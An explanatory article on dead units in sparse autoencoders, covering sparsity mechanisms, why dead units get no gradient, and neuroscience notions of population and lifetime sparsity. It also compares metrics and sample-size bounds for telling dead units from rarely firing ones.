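# Dead units in sparse autoencoders, and how they differ from a sparse code that uses every unit

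## Autoencoders, hidden units and sparsity

An autoencoder is a neural network that learns to reproduce its input. It computes a list of numbers, called the hidden layer, from the input and must then rebuild the input from those numbers. In a sparse autoencoder, nearly all of the numbers are zero for any one input, and the few nonzero ones describe it. Each element of the hidden layer is a unit, though the literature also uses latent, feature, neuron and dictionary element. Since about 2023, the best-known sparse autoencoders have been trained on the internal activity of other neural networks, such as language models. They rewrite that activity as a combination of a few items from a very long list.

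After training, some units in an autoencoder may never activate on any input. Researchers call these units dead. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) at the AI company Anthropic trained an autoencoder with about 34 million units on the language model Claude 3 Sonnet, and roughly 65% of the units were dead at the end. A low average level of activity in the hidden layer can therefore mean either that every unit activates occasionally or that a small group accounts for all the activity and the rest are dead.

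### One input, four units

Take an input x, which is a vector (a list of numbers), and a hidden layer of n units. Unit i has a vector of encoder weights wᵢ, a bias bᵢ, and a decoder vector vᵢ of the same length as the input. One more bias vector, c, serves all the units together. The network computes

pᵢ = wᵢ · (x − c) + bᵢ

zᵢ = ReLU(pᵢ)

x̂ = c + z₁v₁ + z₂v₂ + … + zₙvₙ

The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding up the products. The number pᵢ is the unit's pre-activation. The activation function, ReLU (rectified linear unit), leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The result zᵢ is the unit's activation, and the full list of activations is the code. The decoder then multiplies each unit's decoder vector by that unit's activation and adds up the results to get the reconstruction x̂. Training uses gradient descent to adjust all the weights and biases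 in small steps that lower the reconstruction error ‖x − x̂‖², the squared distance between the input and its reconstruction. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) used this form, and later groups have kept it with small changes.

A toy case shows the parts moving. Let the input have two numbers and the hidden layer four units, with decoder vectors (1, 0), (0, 1), (0.6, 0.8) and (−1, 0). Let each unit's encoder weights equal its decoder vector, set every bias bᵢ to −2, and leave c at zero. For the input (3, 4) the pre-activations are:

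- unit 1: 3 − 2 = 1
- unit 2: 4 − 2 = 2
- unit 3: 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 − 2 = 3
- unit 4: −3 − 2 = −5

ReLU turns these into the code (1, 2, 3, 0). The decoder returns 1 × (1, 0) + 2 × (0, 1) + 3 × (0.6, 0.8) = (2.8, 4.4). This differs from the input by 0.2 in the first coordinate and 0.4 in the second, so the squared error is 0.2.

L0 is the number of units active on one input, so here it is 3. A unit's firing rate is the share of inputs on which it activates. Unit 4 was inactive here, but it activates on any input whose first number is below −2. If one input in fifty meets that condition, the unit's firing rate is 2%. In real autoencoders, a much smaller share of units is active on each input. Templeton and colleagues' largest autoencoder averaged fewer than 300 active units per token (a word or piece of a word), which is under one unit in 100,000.

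### Solving for the code, or computing it in one pass

The toy encoder did not find the best available code. The input (3, 4) is exactly five times the third decoder vector, so the code (0, 0, 5, 0) reconstructs it perfectly with one active unit. The encoder also activates units 1 and 2 because they point partly in the same direction as unit 3, and it computes each pre-activation separately, without adjusting for what unit 3 already reconstructs.

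Sparse coding is an older method than the sparse autoencoder. In *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code* (1996), Olshausen and Field described small patches of natural photographs as weighted sums of learned patterns. Their objective added the squared reconstruction error to a penalty for spreading activity over many coefficients. For each patch, an iterative procedure adjusted the coefficients until the objective changed by less than 1%. After every 100 patches, a gradient step updated the patterns. With 192 patterns and about 400,000 patch presentations, the patterns came to resemble the small oriented edges to which cells in the visual cortex respond. During learning, Olshausen and Field also rescaled each pattern to keep the variance of all the coefficients equal, which prevented any coefficient from staying at zero.

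Sparse coding works well with an overcomplete set of patterns, which has more patterns than the input has dimensions. The patterns then overlap, and many codes can rebuild the same input. Olshausen and Field (1997), in *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set*, pointed out that the sparsity term makes the code use only the patterns a given input needs, so the response of each coefficient depends on which others are available.

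Finding the best possible code means solving a new optimisation problem for every input. An autoencoder instead trains an encoder once, which then produces the code for any input in a single pass. Statisticians call this amortised inference, and the shortfall against the best possible code is the amortisation gap. Biases that close the gap for one input can leave it open for another. In the toy case, biases of −3, −4, 0 and 0 give the perfect code for (3, 4). But with the same biases, the input (3, 0), which unit 1 alone could describe, leaves unit 1 at zero and activates unit 3.

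O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024) proved a general version in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*. Suppose the true codes have N entries, up to K of them nonzero (with K at least 2), and a linear map compresses them into fewer than N dimensions. An encoder made of one linear map and a nonlinearity cannot recover all the codes, even where compressed sensing theory guarantees that they are recoverable. Its pre-activations are a linear function of the compressed input, so they can vary in no more dimensions than that input has. O'Neill and colleagues also trained encoders on the activations of GPT-2, a small language model, and those with extra layers gave more interpretable units than the standard encoder.

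Bricken and colleagues tried several classical methods before choosing the encoder, which takes less compute. They chose it because they had 8 billion data points to process and because they worried that iterative methods are too strong. An iterative method might find structure that the model under study cannot access, since the model works in single passes. If so, some of the amortisation gap is harmless, but nobody can say how much without knowing what structure the model does access.

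### Three ways to impose sparsity

Reconstruction error alone gives an autoencoder no reason to keep its code sparse. Three devices are common.

The first adds a penalty to the loss, which becomes

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₙ)

The sum is the L1 norm of the code (activations are never negative here, so no absolute values are necessary), and λ sets the weight given to sparsity relative to accuracy. With λ = 0.1, the toy code (1, 2, 3, 0) has a loss of 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8, while (0, 0, 5, 0) has a loss of 0.5. The penalty depends on the size of activations as well as their number, so it also pulls the useful ones towards zero, and the code with the lowest loss is (0, 0, 4.95, 0). A network could also reduce the penalty without changing its output by halving an activation and doubling the decoder vector. O'Neill and colleagues prevent this by fixing every decoder vector at length 1, and Templeton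 and colleagues do so by multiplying each activation in the penalty by the length of its decoder vector.

TopK selection enforces sparsity without an L1 penalty. *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) revived this idea from 2013. The autoencoder computes all the pre-activations, keeps the k largest and sets the rest to zero. This fixes L0 at k, so there is no λ to tune. At equal sparsity, TopK autoencoders reconstructed GPT-2's activations better than ReLU autoencoders with an L1 penalty, and the advantage grew with the number of units.

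JumpReLU gives each unit its own learned threshold θᵢ, which is positive. A pre-activation above the threshold passes through unchanged, and anything at or below it becomes zero:

zᵢ = pᵢ if pᵢ > θᵢ, otherwise 0

*Jumping Ahead* (2024) paired JumpReLU with a penalty on L0, the number of active units regardless of their size. This count has no useful gradient, because a small change to a threshold usually leaves it the same and occasionally changes it by one. Training therefore uses an artificial gradient, which reaches a threshold only when a pre-activation falls within a narrow window around it. *Gemma Scope* (2024), a public collection of autoencoders for Google's Gemma 2 models, uses JumpReLU throughout. Like the L1 penalty, and unlike TopK, JumpReLU lets the number of active units vary from input to input.

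Here is the toy input (3, 4) under each rule. The TopK and JumpReLU rows use the same weights with all biases at zero, so the pre-activations are 3, 4, 5 and −3.

| Rule | Code | L0 | Reconstruction | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, biases of −2 | (1, 2, 3, 0) | 3 | (2.8, 4.4) | 0.2 |
| TopK, k = 1 | (0, 0, 5, 0) | 1 | (3, 4) | 0 |
| JumpReLU, thresholds of 4.5 | (0, 0, 5, 0) | 1 | (3, 4) | 0 |
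| Sparse coding, L1 with λ = 0.1 | (0, 0, 4.95, 0) | 1 | (2.97, 3.96) | 0.0025 |

In the ReLU row, a negative bias sets weak responses to zero but also subtracts from the strong ones.

### Why so many units

A single neuron in a network can respond to several unrelated concepts, which makes it hard for interpretability researchers to work out what the network computes. In the one-layer language model that Bricken and colleagues studied, one neuron responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Their explanation was superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own direction, a particular combination of neurons. A 512-dimensional space holds at most 512 mutually perpendicular directions, but it holds vastly more that are nearly perpendicular. These directions overlap slightly, but the overlap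 causes little interference when few concepts are present at once.

If that is right, a wide sparse autoencoder is the natural tool for separating the mixed concepts. It needs more units than the activations have dimensions because there are more concepts than dimensions, and it needs sparsity because the problem otherwise has no unique solution. Bricken and colleagues trained autoencoders with between 512 and 131,072 units on a 512-neuron layer. Within two years, Gao and colleagues had trained one with 16 million units on GPT-4's activations.

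In October 2026, Cammarata challenged the hypothesis in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, arguing that researchers, himself included, had misread the classic examples. He rebuilt the image network behind the most famous example with ordinary architectural improvements, and nearly all the neurons in its last layer became easy to interpret, where almost none had been before. His results for language models are preliminary, and he calls his account a working hypothesis. If it holds up, the case for training a second network to untangle the first becomes much weaker. The dispute does not affect how units die in that second network.

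Sparse autoencoders are still widely used as of late 2026, mostly for discovery. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov et al., 2026) reviews 138 studies and recommends starting with a simpler method, such as a classifier on the raw activations, when the target is already known. According to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from its long-running effort to decompose models completely and towards nearer-term safety work.

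### Dead units and the missing gradient

A dead unit is one that activates on no input. Nobody can check every possible input, so in practice researchers call a unit dead if it doesn't activate on a stated sample, such as the 10 million tokens Templeton and colleagues used. Dead units reduce an autoencoder's capacity. Simon, Adams and Zou (2026) note in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* that an autoencoder with 32,000 units can represent at most 9,600 concepts if 70% of its units are dead.

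One might expect training to repair this, since idle units are a waste and gradient descent is supposed to reduce waste. For a silent ReLU unit it has nothing to work with. Write L for the loss. By the chain rule, the gradient on the unit's encoder weights for one input is

∂L/∂wᵢ = (∂L/∂zᵢ) × ReLU′(pᵢ) × (x − c)

The middle factor is the slope of ReLU, which is 1 for a positive pre-activation and 0 for a negative one. Unit 4 in the toy case had a pre-activation of −5. Changing its first weight from −1 to −0.99 raises the pre-activation to −4.97, but the output is still zero and the loss does not change. The gradient for the bias bᵢ is zero for the same reason. The decoder vector's gradient, −2zᵢ(x − x̂), is also zero because zᵢ is zero.

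On a single input this is harmless, and it happens to nearly every unit in a sparse code. Unit 4 gets a gradient whenever an input's first number is below −2. But if every input in the data has a positive first number, the gradient is always zero and the unit's weights never change, however long training runs and however badly the autoencoder reconstructs. With TopK, a unit can also get stuck if its positive pre-activations never rank among the k largest, because it then outputs zero on every input.

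There is one way for a dead unit to revive without receiving a gradient itself. All the units share the bias vector c, so the live ones keep changing it, which also shifts the pre-activations of the dead ones. Simon and colleagues found that units do revive this way, but that it can be prohibitively slow when the inputs lie far from zero.

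## Two different codes with the same average sparsity

A table can show which of an autoencoder's units are active on each input in a dataset, with one row per input and one column per unit. A cell contains 1 if the unit is active on that input and 0 otherwise. The share of 1s in a row is L0 for that input divided by the number of units, and the share of 1s in a column is that unit's firing rate.

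A code has population sparsity if few units are active on each input, so its rows contain few 1s. It has lifetime sparsity if each unit is active on few inputs, so its columns contain few 1s. Both terms come from neuroscience, where a row shows how a population of cells responds to one stimulus and a column shows how one cell responds to many.

The average share of 1s per row and the average share per column both equal the total number of 1s divided by the number of cells in the table, which is the average activation fraction. Földiák (2002), in *Sparse coding in the primate cortex*, drew this table for neurons and noted the equality. The average depends on how many 1s the table contains, not on which columns they fall in. With four inputs and four units, four 1s down the diagonal and four 1s stacked in the first column both give 25%, but the stacked table has three dead units.

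### Codes A, B and C

Suppose a hidden layer has 1,000 units and each input activates exactly 50 of them, so the average activation fraction is 0.05. At least three different codes fit this description. In code A, the same 50 units fire on every input and the other 950 are dead. In code B, every unit fires on 5% of inputs. In code C, 100 units each fire on half of the inputs and the other 900 are dead.

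| | Code A | Code B | Code C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live units | 50 | 1,000 | 100 |
| Firing rate of each live unit | 100% | 5% | 50% |
| L0 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Average activation fraction | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Possible sets of active units | 1 | about 2²⁸² | about 2⁹⁶ |
| Active units that two inputs share, on average | 50 | 2.5 | 25 |

Any 50 of the live units are a possible set of active units. Code A has only one such set, so knowing which units are active gives no information about the input, and all the information is in the sizes of the activations. The choice of active units can carry up to 282 bits in code B and up to 96 bits in code C.

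These counts are upper limits, because a dataset cannot produce more active sets than it has inputs. Even the 8 billion data points that Bricken and colleagues had to process are only about 2³³. Földiák similarly notes that brains will never encounter as many patterns as a dense code could represent. Code C therefore has enough distinct sets, but they overlap too much. If active units are chosen at random, two unrelated inputs share half their active units under code C and one in twenty under code B. A unit that fires on half of all inputs is also unlikely to represent one specific concept.

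The firing rates of all the units add up to the mean L0. A mean L0 of 50 can come from 50 units that fire on every input, 1,000 that fire on 5% of inputs, or 100 that fire on half of them. So if no unit fires on more than a fraction u of inputs, the number of live units must be at least the mean L0 divided by u. With a limit of 10%, at least 500 units must be live. Code A can have 950 dead units only because the other 50 fire on every input, which is twenty times the average rate across all 1,000 units.

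Dead units also make a code look sparser than it is. Deleting the 900 dead units from code C changes none of its reconstructions but raises the average activation fraction from 0.05 to 0.5. Adding 100 units that never fire would then halve the fraction.

### What 50 fixed units can reconstruct

Code A has a limit that a little algebra makes exact. An always-on unit has a positive pre-activation on every input, so ReLU never changes it. If units 1 to 50 are the live ones, the reconstruction is

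x̂ = c + (w₁ · (x − c) + b₁)v₁ + … + (w₅₀ · (x − c) + b₅₀)v₅₀

Collecting the terms that contain x gives

x̂ = Mx + d, with M = v₁w₁ᵀ + … + v₅₀w₅₀ᵀ

Here d is a constant vector, and each vᵢwᵢᵀ is a matrix formed by multiplying a column by a row. The reconstruction is a matrix multiplication plus a constant, so it is an affine function of the input, with no nonlinearity left. M is the sum of 50 such column-row products, so its rank is at most 50, and the reconstructions can vary in at most 50 independent directions, however many dimensions the input has.

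Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the perpendicular directions in which the data vary most and keeps only the part of each input that lies along them. With 50 components, it has the lowest mean squared error of any affine map of rank 50 or less. Field (1994), in *What Is the Goal of Sensory Coding?*, calls this compact coding, because it represents the input with a reduced number of cells at minimal error. Code A can at best equal PCA, even with a better encoder, because every combination of the same 50 decoder vectors lies in one 50-dimensional flat (the equivalent of a line or plane in more dimensions), and PCA already finds the best flat and the nearest point on it.

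Code C has a similar limit. Its active set changes from input to input, but every reconstruction lies in the affine subspace spanned by its 100 live decoder vectors, so it cannot reconstruct the data more accurately than PCA with 100 components. Code B uses only 50 decoder vectors at a time but can choose them from 1,000.

The difference can be very large. Let each input be a list of 1,000 numbers in which 50, at random positions, are positive and the rest are zero. Code B can give each position its own unit and reconstruct every input perfectly. No direction in the data stands out from the others, so PCA captures only about 5% of the variance with 50 components and about 10% with 100. Codes A and C can do no better than that. This example was chosen to favor code B. If the inputs varied in only 50 directions, code A could also reconstruct them perfectly, despite its dead units.

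### Population and lifetime sparsity in neuroscience

In neuroscience, Rolls and Treves (1990), in *The relative advantages of sparse versus distributed encoding for associative neuronal networks*, examined when sparse coding increases the number of memories a network can store. Földiák places codes on a scale according to the fraction of units active at once. A local code, at one end, uses a single unit for each item, as a keyboard uses one key for each letter. N units can then represent only N items, and nothing learned about one item carries over to another. A dense code, at the other end, has about half its units active, like the binary codes that computers use for characters. It can represent up to 2ᴺ items, but the patterns overlap so heavily that learning a new one disturbs the old ones. A sparse code lies between the two and provides most of the capacity needed, with much less interference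 than a dense code.

That scale describes rows, but the experiments mostly measured columns, because showing many pictures to one neuron was easier than recording many neurons at once. Rolls and Treves (2011) give a standard measure for a single neuron, the square of its mean response divided by its mean squared response. For a neuron that is either on or off, this equals the firing rate as defined here, the share of stimuli that activate it. Real neurons respond in degrees, and their scores also depend on which level of activity is counted as zero. One face-selective cell from Rolls and Tovee (1995) scored 0.69 on raw firing rates and 0.19 after its spontaneous activity was subtracted. Autoencoders with ReLU avoid that problem because their inactive units output exactly zero.

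For years, researchers treated row and column measurements as interchangeable. Willmore and Tolhurst pointed out in 2001 that the two needed separating, as Lehky, Kiani and colleagues (2011) recount in *Statistics of visual responses in primate inferotemporal cortex to object stimuli*. Foldiak and Endres (2008) explain in *Sparse coding* that the row and column averages are equal for on/off units, where measuring sparsity means counting 1s, but generally differ for measures that depend on the size of responses in a more complicated way.

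Lehky and colleagues compared row and column sparsity in a table of 674 neurons' responses to 806 photographs, from a region of the monkey brain involved in recognising objects. They measured sparsity by kurtosis, which is high when most values sit close together and a few are extreme. The rows were sparser than the columns, mainly because some neurons had a much wider range of responses than others. As an exaggerated example, suppose one cell responds to every picture at strength 100 and 99 others respond to every picture at strength 1. Each row then looks very sparse, because one response is far above the rest, but no cell distinguishes one picture from another. In Code A, too, each row is sparse although no unit is selective.

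Direct measurements of rows came later. *Large-scale two-photon imaging revealed super-sparse population codes in the V1 superficial layer* (2018) describes simultaneous recordings from a large population of neurons in the primary visual cortex of awake macaques. Only about 0.5% of the neurons responded to a given natural image at half their maximum strength or more. Population and lifetime sparseness were comparable in these neurons, so the two can agree in practice, but both have to be measured to know whether they do.

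### When does a sparse code count as distributed?

Researchers have used "sparse distributed" in several senses, which codes A, B and C illustrate. For Rolls and Treves, it means that several neurons represent each item and only a small proportion of all the neurons is active at a time. Code A meets that definition. Foldiak and Endres also expect a different subset of units for each stimulus, which excludes code A but allows code C. Field's definition is the strictest, and only code B meets it, because it requires all cells to be equally likely to respond across the whole class of images, with a low probability for any single image.

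In *Why Regularized Auto-Encoders Learn Sparse Representation?*, Arpit, Zhou and colleagues (2016) applied the distinction to autoencoders. They call a representation sparse if most activations are zero, and sparse distributed if every unit also takes part in representing the data. They name dead units as a major difference between the two, because a network can reach the same sparsity by leaving most of its units dead, which they consider undesirable.

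Arpit and colleagues treat sparsity as a property of a single unit, the share of inputs on which it is inactive. But they wanted to compare autoencoders trained with different settings, and they couldn't match the units of one network to those of another. So they averaged over all the units, which gives the average activation fraction but loses the information about individual units. To recover some of that information, they also tracked the fraction of dead units.

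For codes A, B and C, dividing the average activation fraction by the fraction of units that are live gives the mean firing rate of a live unit: 0.05/0.05 = 1 for code A, 0.05/1 = 0.05 for code B and 0.05/0.1 = 0.5 for code C. Arpit and colleagues wanted as few dead units as possible and wanted every live unit to activate on only a small fraction of inputs. Code C meets neither goal, because 90% of its units are dead and its live units activate on half of inputs on average. Removing the dead units would not lower that firing rate.

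Lifetime sparsity alone does not prevent dead units. A dead unit never fires, so it satisfies a rule that each unit should fire rarely. *No more meta-parameter tuning in unsupervised sparse feature learning* (Romero, Radeva and Gatta, 2014) credits lifetime sparsity with preventing dead units, but its strong version also requires every unit to activate on the same number of inputs, and this added requirement is what rules out dead units.

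In *Sparse Filtering*, Ngiam, Koh and colleagues (2011) treat evenness as a separate property called high dispersal, which requires the mean squared activation to be roughly the same for every unit. They argue that population sparsity and high dispersal together produce lifetime sparsity, because if most of the table is zeros and the zeros are spread evenly over the columns, each column is mostly zeros. But equal mean squares do not imply equal numbers of zeros. A unit with an activation of 1 on every input has a mean square of 1, and so does a unit with an activation of 10 on 1% of inputs and 0 on the rest. Romero and colleagues object on similar grounds that high dispersal does not guarantee that each unit has only a few activations. High dispersal excludes dead units, whose mean square is zero, but it can allow units that are always on.

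### Duplicates, always-on units and rare concepts

A code can have no dead units and still waste most of its capacity. For example, the 1,000 units could form 20 blocks of 50 identical units, with exactly one block active on each input and each block active on 5% of inputs. As in code B, L0 would be 50 and every unit would fire on 5% of inputs. But the code would have only 20 possible active sets and 20 distinct decoder vectors, making it in effect a local code with 20 units.

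Foldiak and Endres consider a more extreme case, where all units are perfectly correlated. If 1,000 units all fired together on 5% of inputs, the mean L0 would be 50, even though each input would activate either all of them or none. To rule this out, they require accurate reconstruction as well as selective units.

Trained networks can contain partial duplicates. Makhzani and Frey (2014), in *Winner-Take-All Autoencoders*, trained an autoencoder with 256 units on pictures of faces, letting each unit be active on 5% of the inputs in a training batch. It learned separate units for the same mouths, noses and glasses in different positions. Makhzani and Frey count these units as redundant, although they are not exact copies, since a mouth in one place and a mouth in another appear in different pictures. Even exact copies are useful in brains, because they protect against failure. Földiák calculates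 that duplicating a unit with 99% reliability raises the reliability to 99.99%, if the two fail independently. Copying a unit in an autoencoder gives no such protection, because identical units compute identical numbers.

Counting dead units can also miss the problem of always-on units. If 40 units are always on and the other 960 share the remaining 10 places equally, each of the 960 fires on about 1% of inputs. L0 is still 50 and no unit is dead, but there are only about 2⁷⁷ possible active sets, fewer than in code C with its 900 dead units. This code fails Arpit and colleagues' requirement that live units activate on few inputs, but it would meet a requirement that every unit take part.

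An always-on unit can be useful if its activation varies with some property that every input has, such as the overall brightness of a photograph. It then works much like a principal component. Ngiam and colleagues note that the leading components of PCA are almost always active. If the activation barely changes, however, the unit adds nearly the same vector to every reconstruction, which the bias c could do without the unit.

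Rare concepts raise the opposite difficulty. A unit for a concept that occurs once in 10 million tokens will probably not fire on a sample of a million, so on that sample it looks the same as a dead unit. Neuroscientists face the same problem. Földiák describes how a cell that responds to only one object shows only background activity while the experimenter tries other objects, and the experimenter soon moves on to the next cell. Lehky and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure would have missed such silent cells, though they expected them to be few. Whether a unit takes part in a code depends on the inputs, so the definition of a sparse distributed code has to refer to all the data the code is meant for.

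Rare concepts are also the best argument against requiring equal use. If all the units in Templeton and colleagues' largest autoencoder had fired equally often, each would have fired less than once in 113,000 tokens. Full stops are far more common than this in ordinary text, and the names of most chemicals are much rarer. To equalise the rates, the autoencoder would have to divide full stops among thousands of units, and a unit for a rare chemical would also have to fire on unrelated text.

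Field's condition of equal probability is therefore too strict for this purpose, though it may suit a model of early vision. *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons* (2026) reports that lifetime sparseness varies widely between neighbouring cells in the primary visual cortex, so even real cells there depart from the condition. Ngiam and colleagues enforced high dispersal to prevent the same units from always being active, but they did not consider it strictly necessary for a good code. Arpit and colleagues require only that every unit fire on some inputs and that none fire on most of them, so one unit may fire a thousand times as often as another.

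## How to tell a dead unit from a rarely used one

Codes A, B and C all have an L0 of 50, so a description of an autoencoder needs at least one more number to distinguish between them. The several numbers in use differ in how a unit that never fired in the sample is counted, and all of them depend on the sample size.

### Scoring codes A, B and C

Write fᵢ for the firing rate of unit i, measured on a sample of N inputs, and n for the number of units. The simplest measure is the dead fraction:

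D = (number of units with fᵢ = 0) / n

The share of dead units is 95% for code A, zero for code B and 90% for code C. A and C have similar shares, although A's live units fire constantly and C's fire half the time. The measure also counts a unit that fired once in 10 million inputs the same as one that fired on all of them.

A histogram of firing rates keeps that information. Bricken and colleagues, who call the firing rate feature density, plotted it on a logarithmic scale. Most of their units had rates between one in a thousand and one in a million, which a linear axis would put in a single bar. They compared training runs by the number of units recovered and by how rare the rarest of those were. On a log₁₀ axis, code A has 50 units at 0 (a firing rate of 1), code B has 1,000 at about −1.3 and code C has 100 at about −0.3. A firing rate of zero has no logarithm, so dead units don't appear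 on the plot unless they have a separate bar.

The Treves-Rolls measure, described earlier for single neurons, also uses the sizes of the activations:

aᵢ = (mean of zᵢ)² / (mean of zᵢ²)

For an on/off unit this is just the firing rate. More generally, suppose a unit's nonzero activations have mean m and mean square s. Then

aᵢ = (fᵢm)² / (fᵢs) = fᵢ × m²/s

m² never exceeds s, so the score is at most the firing rate. The score falls as the activations become more variable. A unit that always fires, with exponentially distributed activations, scores 0.5, the same as an on/off unit that fires on half of all inputs.

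A dead unit has a mean of zero and a mean square of zero, so its score is 0/0, which is undefined. This is a problem because researchers usually want one figure per network. *The Role of Architectural and Learning Constraints in Neural Network Models*, for example, averages the score over all hidden neurons. If the analyst drops the undefined scores, the averages for codes A, B and C are 1, 0.05 and 0.5. These averages are correct for the live units but don't show how many units are dead. If 900 of code B's units died and the rest didn't change, its average would still be 0.05.

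Adding a tiny constant to the denominator, a common way to avoid a division error, turns each 0/0 into 0. The three averages are then 0.05, 0.05 and 0.05, so the measure can no longer tell the codes apart. A rescaled version, which *Bidirectional generative adversarial representation learning for natural stimulus synthesis* takes from Vinje and Gallant, is worse still in this respect:

Sᵢ = (1 − aᵢ) / (1 − 1/N)

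On this measure, a unit that responds to a single input scores 1. A dead unit with aᵢ set to 0 scores slightly above 1, so it looks like the most selective unit in the network.

Entropy handles dead units without any special rule. Let qᵢ be unit i's share of all the firing:

qᵢ = fᵢ / (f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ)

H = −(q₁ ln q₁ + q₂ ln q₂ + … + qₙ ln qₙ)

effective number of units = e^H

A dead unit adds nothing to the entropy H, because q ln q goes to zero as q does. If k units share the firing equally, H is ln k and the effective number of units is k, so the effective numbers for codes A, B and C are 50, 1,000 and 100.

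| Measure | Code A | Code B | Code C |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Dead fraction | 95% | 0% | 90% |
| Position of live units on a log₁₀ axis | 0 | −1.3 | −0.3 |
| Mean Treves-Rolls score, live units only | 1 | 0.05 | 0.5 |
| Mean Treves-Rolls score, dead units set to 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Effective number of units | 50 | 1,000 | 100 |

The effective number also reflects always-on units, which the dead fraction misses. The earlier code, in which 40 units are always on and 960 share the other 10 places, has no dead units, but its effective number is only about 125.

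The same property means the measure gives little weight to rare concepts. Suppose 500 units each fire on 9.9% of inputs and another 500 each fire on 0.1%. L0 is 50 again, and the effective number is about 529, so the second 500 units add only 29 to the score, even though they may all represent real but uncommon things. A low effective number is a reason to look at the histogram, but it doesn't show on its own that anything is wrong.

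The Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality, behaves similarly. It is 0.95, 0 and 0.90 for the three codes. *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports it alongside entropy and the fraction of dead units. A TopK autoencoder in that paper had a Gini coefficient of 0.903, and the top 10% of its units accounted for about 86% of the total activation.

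None of these measures detects duplicates. The code made of 20 blocks of 50 identical units has an effective number of 1,000. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) uses the same exponential of an entropy, but computes the entropy from the eigenvalues of the matrix that records how strongly each pair of units is active together. The result, called the effective rank, is 20 for the 20 blocks. If every activation is 0 or 1 and the active sets are random, the effective rank is 1 for code A, about 860 for code B and about 20 for code C. Code A scores 1 because its rows are then all identical.

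### What silence over N inputs can prove

All these scores treat a measured firing rate of zero as a true rate of zero. A unit with true firing rate f stays silent on N independent inputs with probability (1 − f)ᴺ, which is very close to e^(−fN) for small f.

In a sample of 10 million inputs, a unit that fires on average once in a million inputs has about a 1 in 22,000 chance of never firing. The chance is 37% for a unit that fires once in 10 million inputs, and 90% for one that fires once in 100 million.

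The same formula also gives an upper limit on the firing rate of a unit that never fired. Setting e^(−fN) to 0.05 gives fN = ln 20, or about 3. So if a unit is silent over N inputs, its rate is below 3/N with 95% confidence. For 10 million inputs, that limit is 3 in 10 million. Medical researchers call this the rule of three. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for drug trials in which nobody had a bad reaction, and warns that such a trial doesn't show that the drug never causes one.

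The bound applies to one unit at a time. If each of the 34 million units in Templeton and colleagues' largest autoencoder fired on an average of 3 in 10 million tokens, about 1.7 million of them would still not fire in a 10-million-token window. A bound that covers all 34 million units together at 95% confidence is ln(34 million/0.05)/N, or about 2 in a million tokens.

Independence is the weaker assumption, because tokens in the same document tend to share a subject. Suppose a sample of 10 million tokens consists of 10,000 documents of 1,000 tokens each, and a unit for some obscure subject fires 100 times in one of every 100,000 documents and nowhere else. Its firing rate is one in a million, so by the formula, the sample would almost certainly include it firing. But there is a 90% chance that the sample contains no document on that subject. Spreading the sample over more documents reduces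 this risk. Bricken and colleagues, for example, took only 250 tokens from each of 40 million contexts and shuffled them.

A rarely used unit can also be mistaken for a dead one in weather data. MacMillan and Ouellette (2025), in *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model*, trained autoencoders on GraphCast, a forecasting model that represents the globe as 40,962 points every six hours. They call a unit dead after it has been silent for 5 million points, which is about 122 snapshots of the globe. In date order, these snapshots would span about 30 days, so a unit for a seasonal pattern could be silent for all of them and be counted as dead.

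A rarely used unit can also look dead if the test inputs are the wrong kind. In *Sparse Representation of Sounds in the Unanesthetized Auditory Cortex*, half of the rat neurons did not respond to any of the simple sounds presented, which contributed to the measured population sparseness. Those neurons may have been silent in general or needed a more complicated sound.

The right window length depends on the autoencoder. If all n units fired equally often, each would fire N × L0/n times in a window of N inputs, where L0 is the average number of units active on each input. Simon and colleagues evaluated autoencoders on 100,000 examples and found that dead fractions stopped changing at about that sample size. In a sample that large, an evenly used unit would fire about 780 times in an autoencoder with 8,192 units and 64 active on each input, but less than once in Templeton and colleagues' largest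 autoencoder.

### Definitions in use

Most studies call a unit dead if it does not fire over a set amount of data. Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, uses the last 10 million activations of training and counts no unit as dead before the autoencoder has seen that many. At most 3 of 16,384 units met this definition. *Explanations that Transfer* (2026), which studies autoencoders for medical search, counts a unit as dead if it never fires on anything in the training corpus or the training queries. Checking all of this data leaves no sampling error for that collection, but a new query could still activate a unit counted as dead.

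In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) count the units that never fire on their evaluation set. Their data are synthetic, so they know how often each true feature occurs. The rarest features have a base probability of 1 in 2,000, so a sample of 6,000 has a 95% chance of including any given one of them.

Other definitions call a unit dead if it fires less often than some minimum rate, so they include some units that do fire. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) sets the minimum at one in a million. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, gives 0.01% as an example and says the threshold should depend on the setting.

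The last two columns of this table apply the formulas above, treating inputs as independent.

| Source | A unit is dead if it | Silence puts the rate below | Chance that a one-in-a-million unit looks dead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simon and colleagues, evaluation | is silent on 100,000 held-out examples | 3 in 100,000 | 90% |
| Simon and colleagues, training | is silent for 256,000 examples | 1.2 in 100,000 | 77% |
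| MacMillan and Ouellette | is silent for 5 million points | 6 in 10 million | 0.7% |
| Li | is silent for 10 million activations | 3 in 10 million | 0.005% |
| Templeton and colleagues | is silent on 10 million tokens | 3 in 10 million | 0.005% |
| Bricken and colleagues | is silent for 12,500 training steps (102 million activations) | 3 in 100 million | practically zero |
| *Explanations that Transfer* | is silent on the training corpus and queries | depends on corpus size | depends on corpus size |
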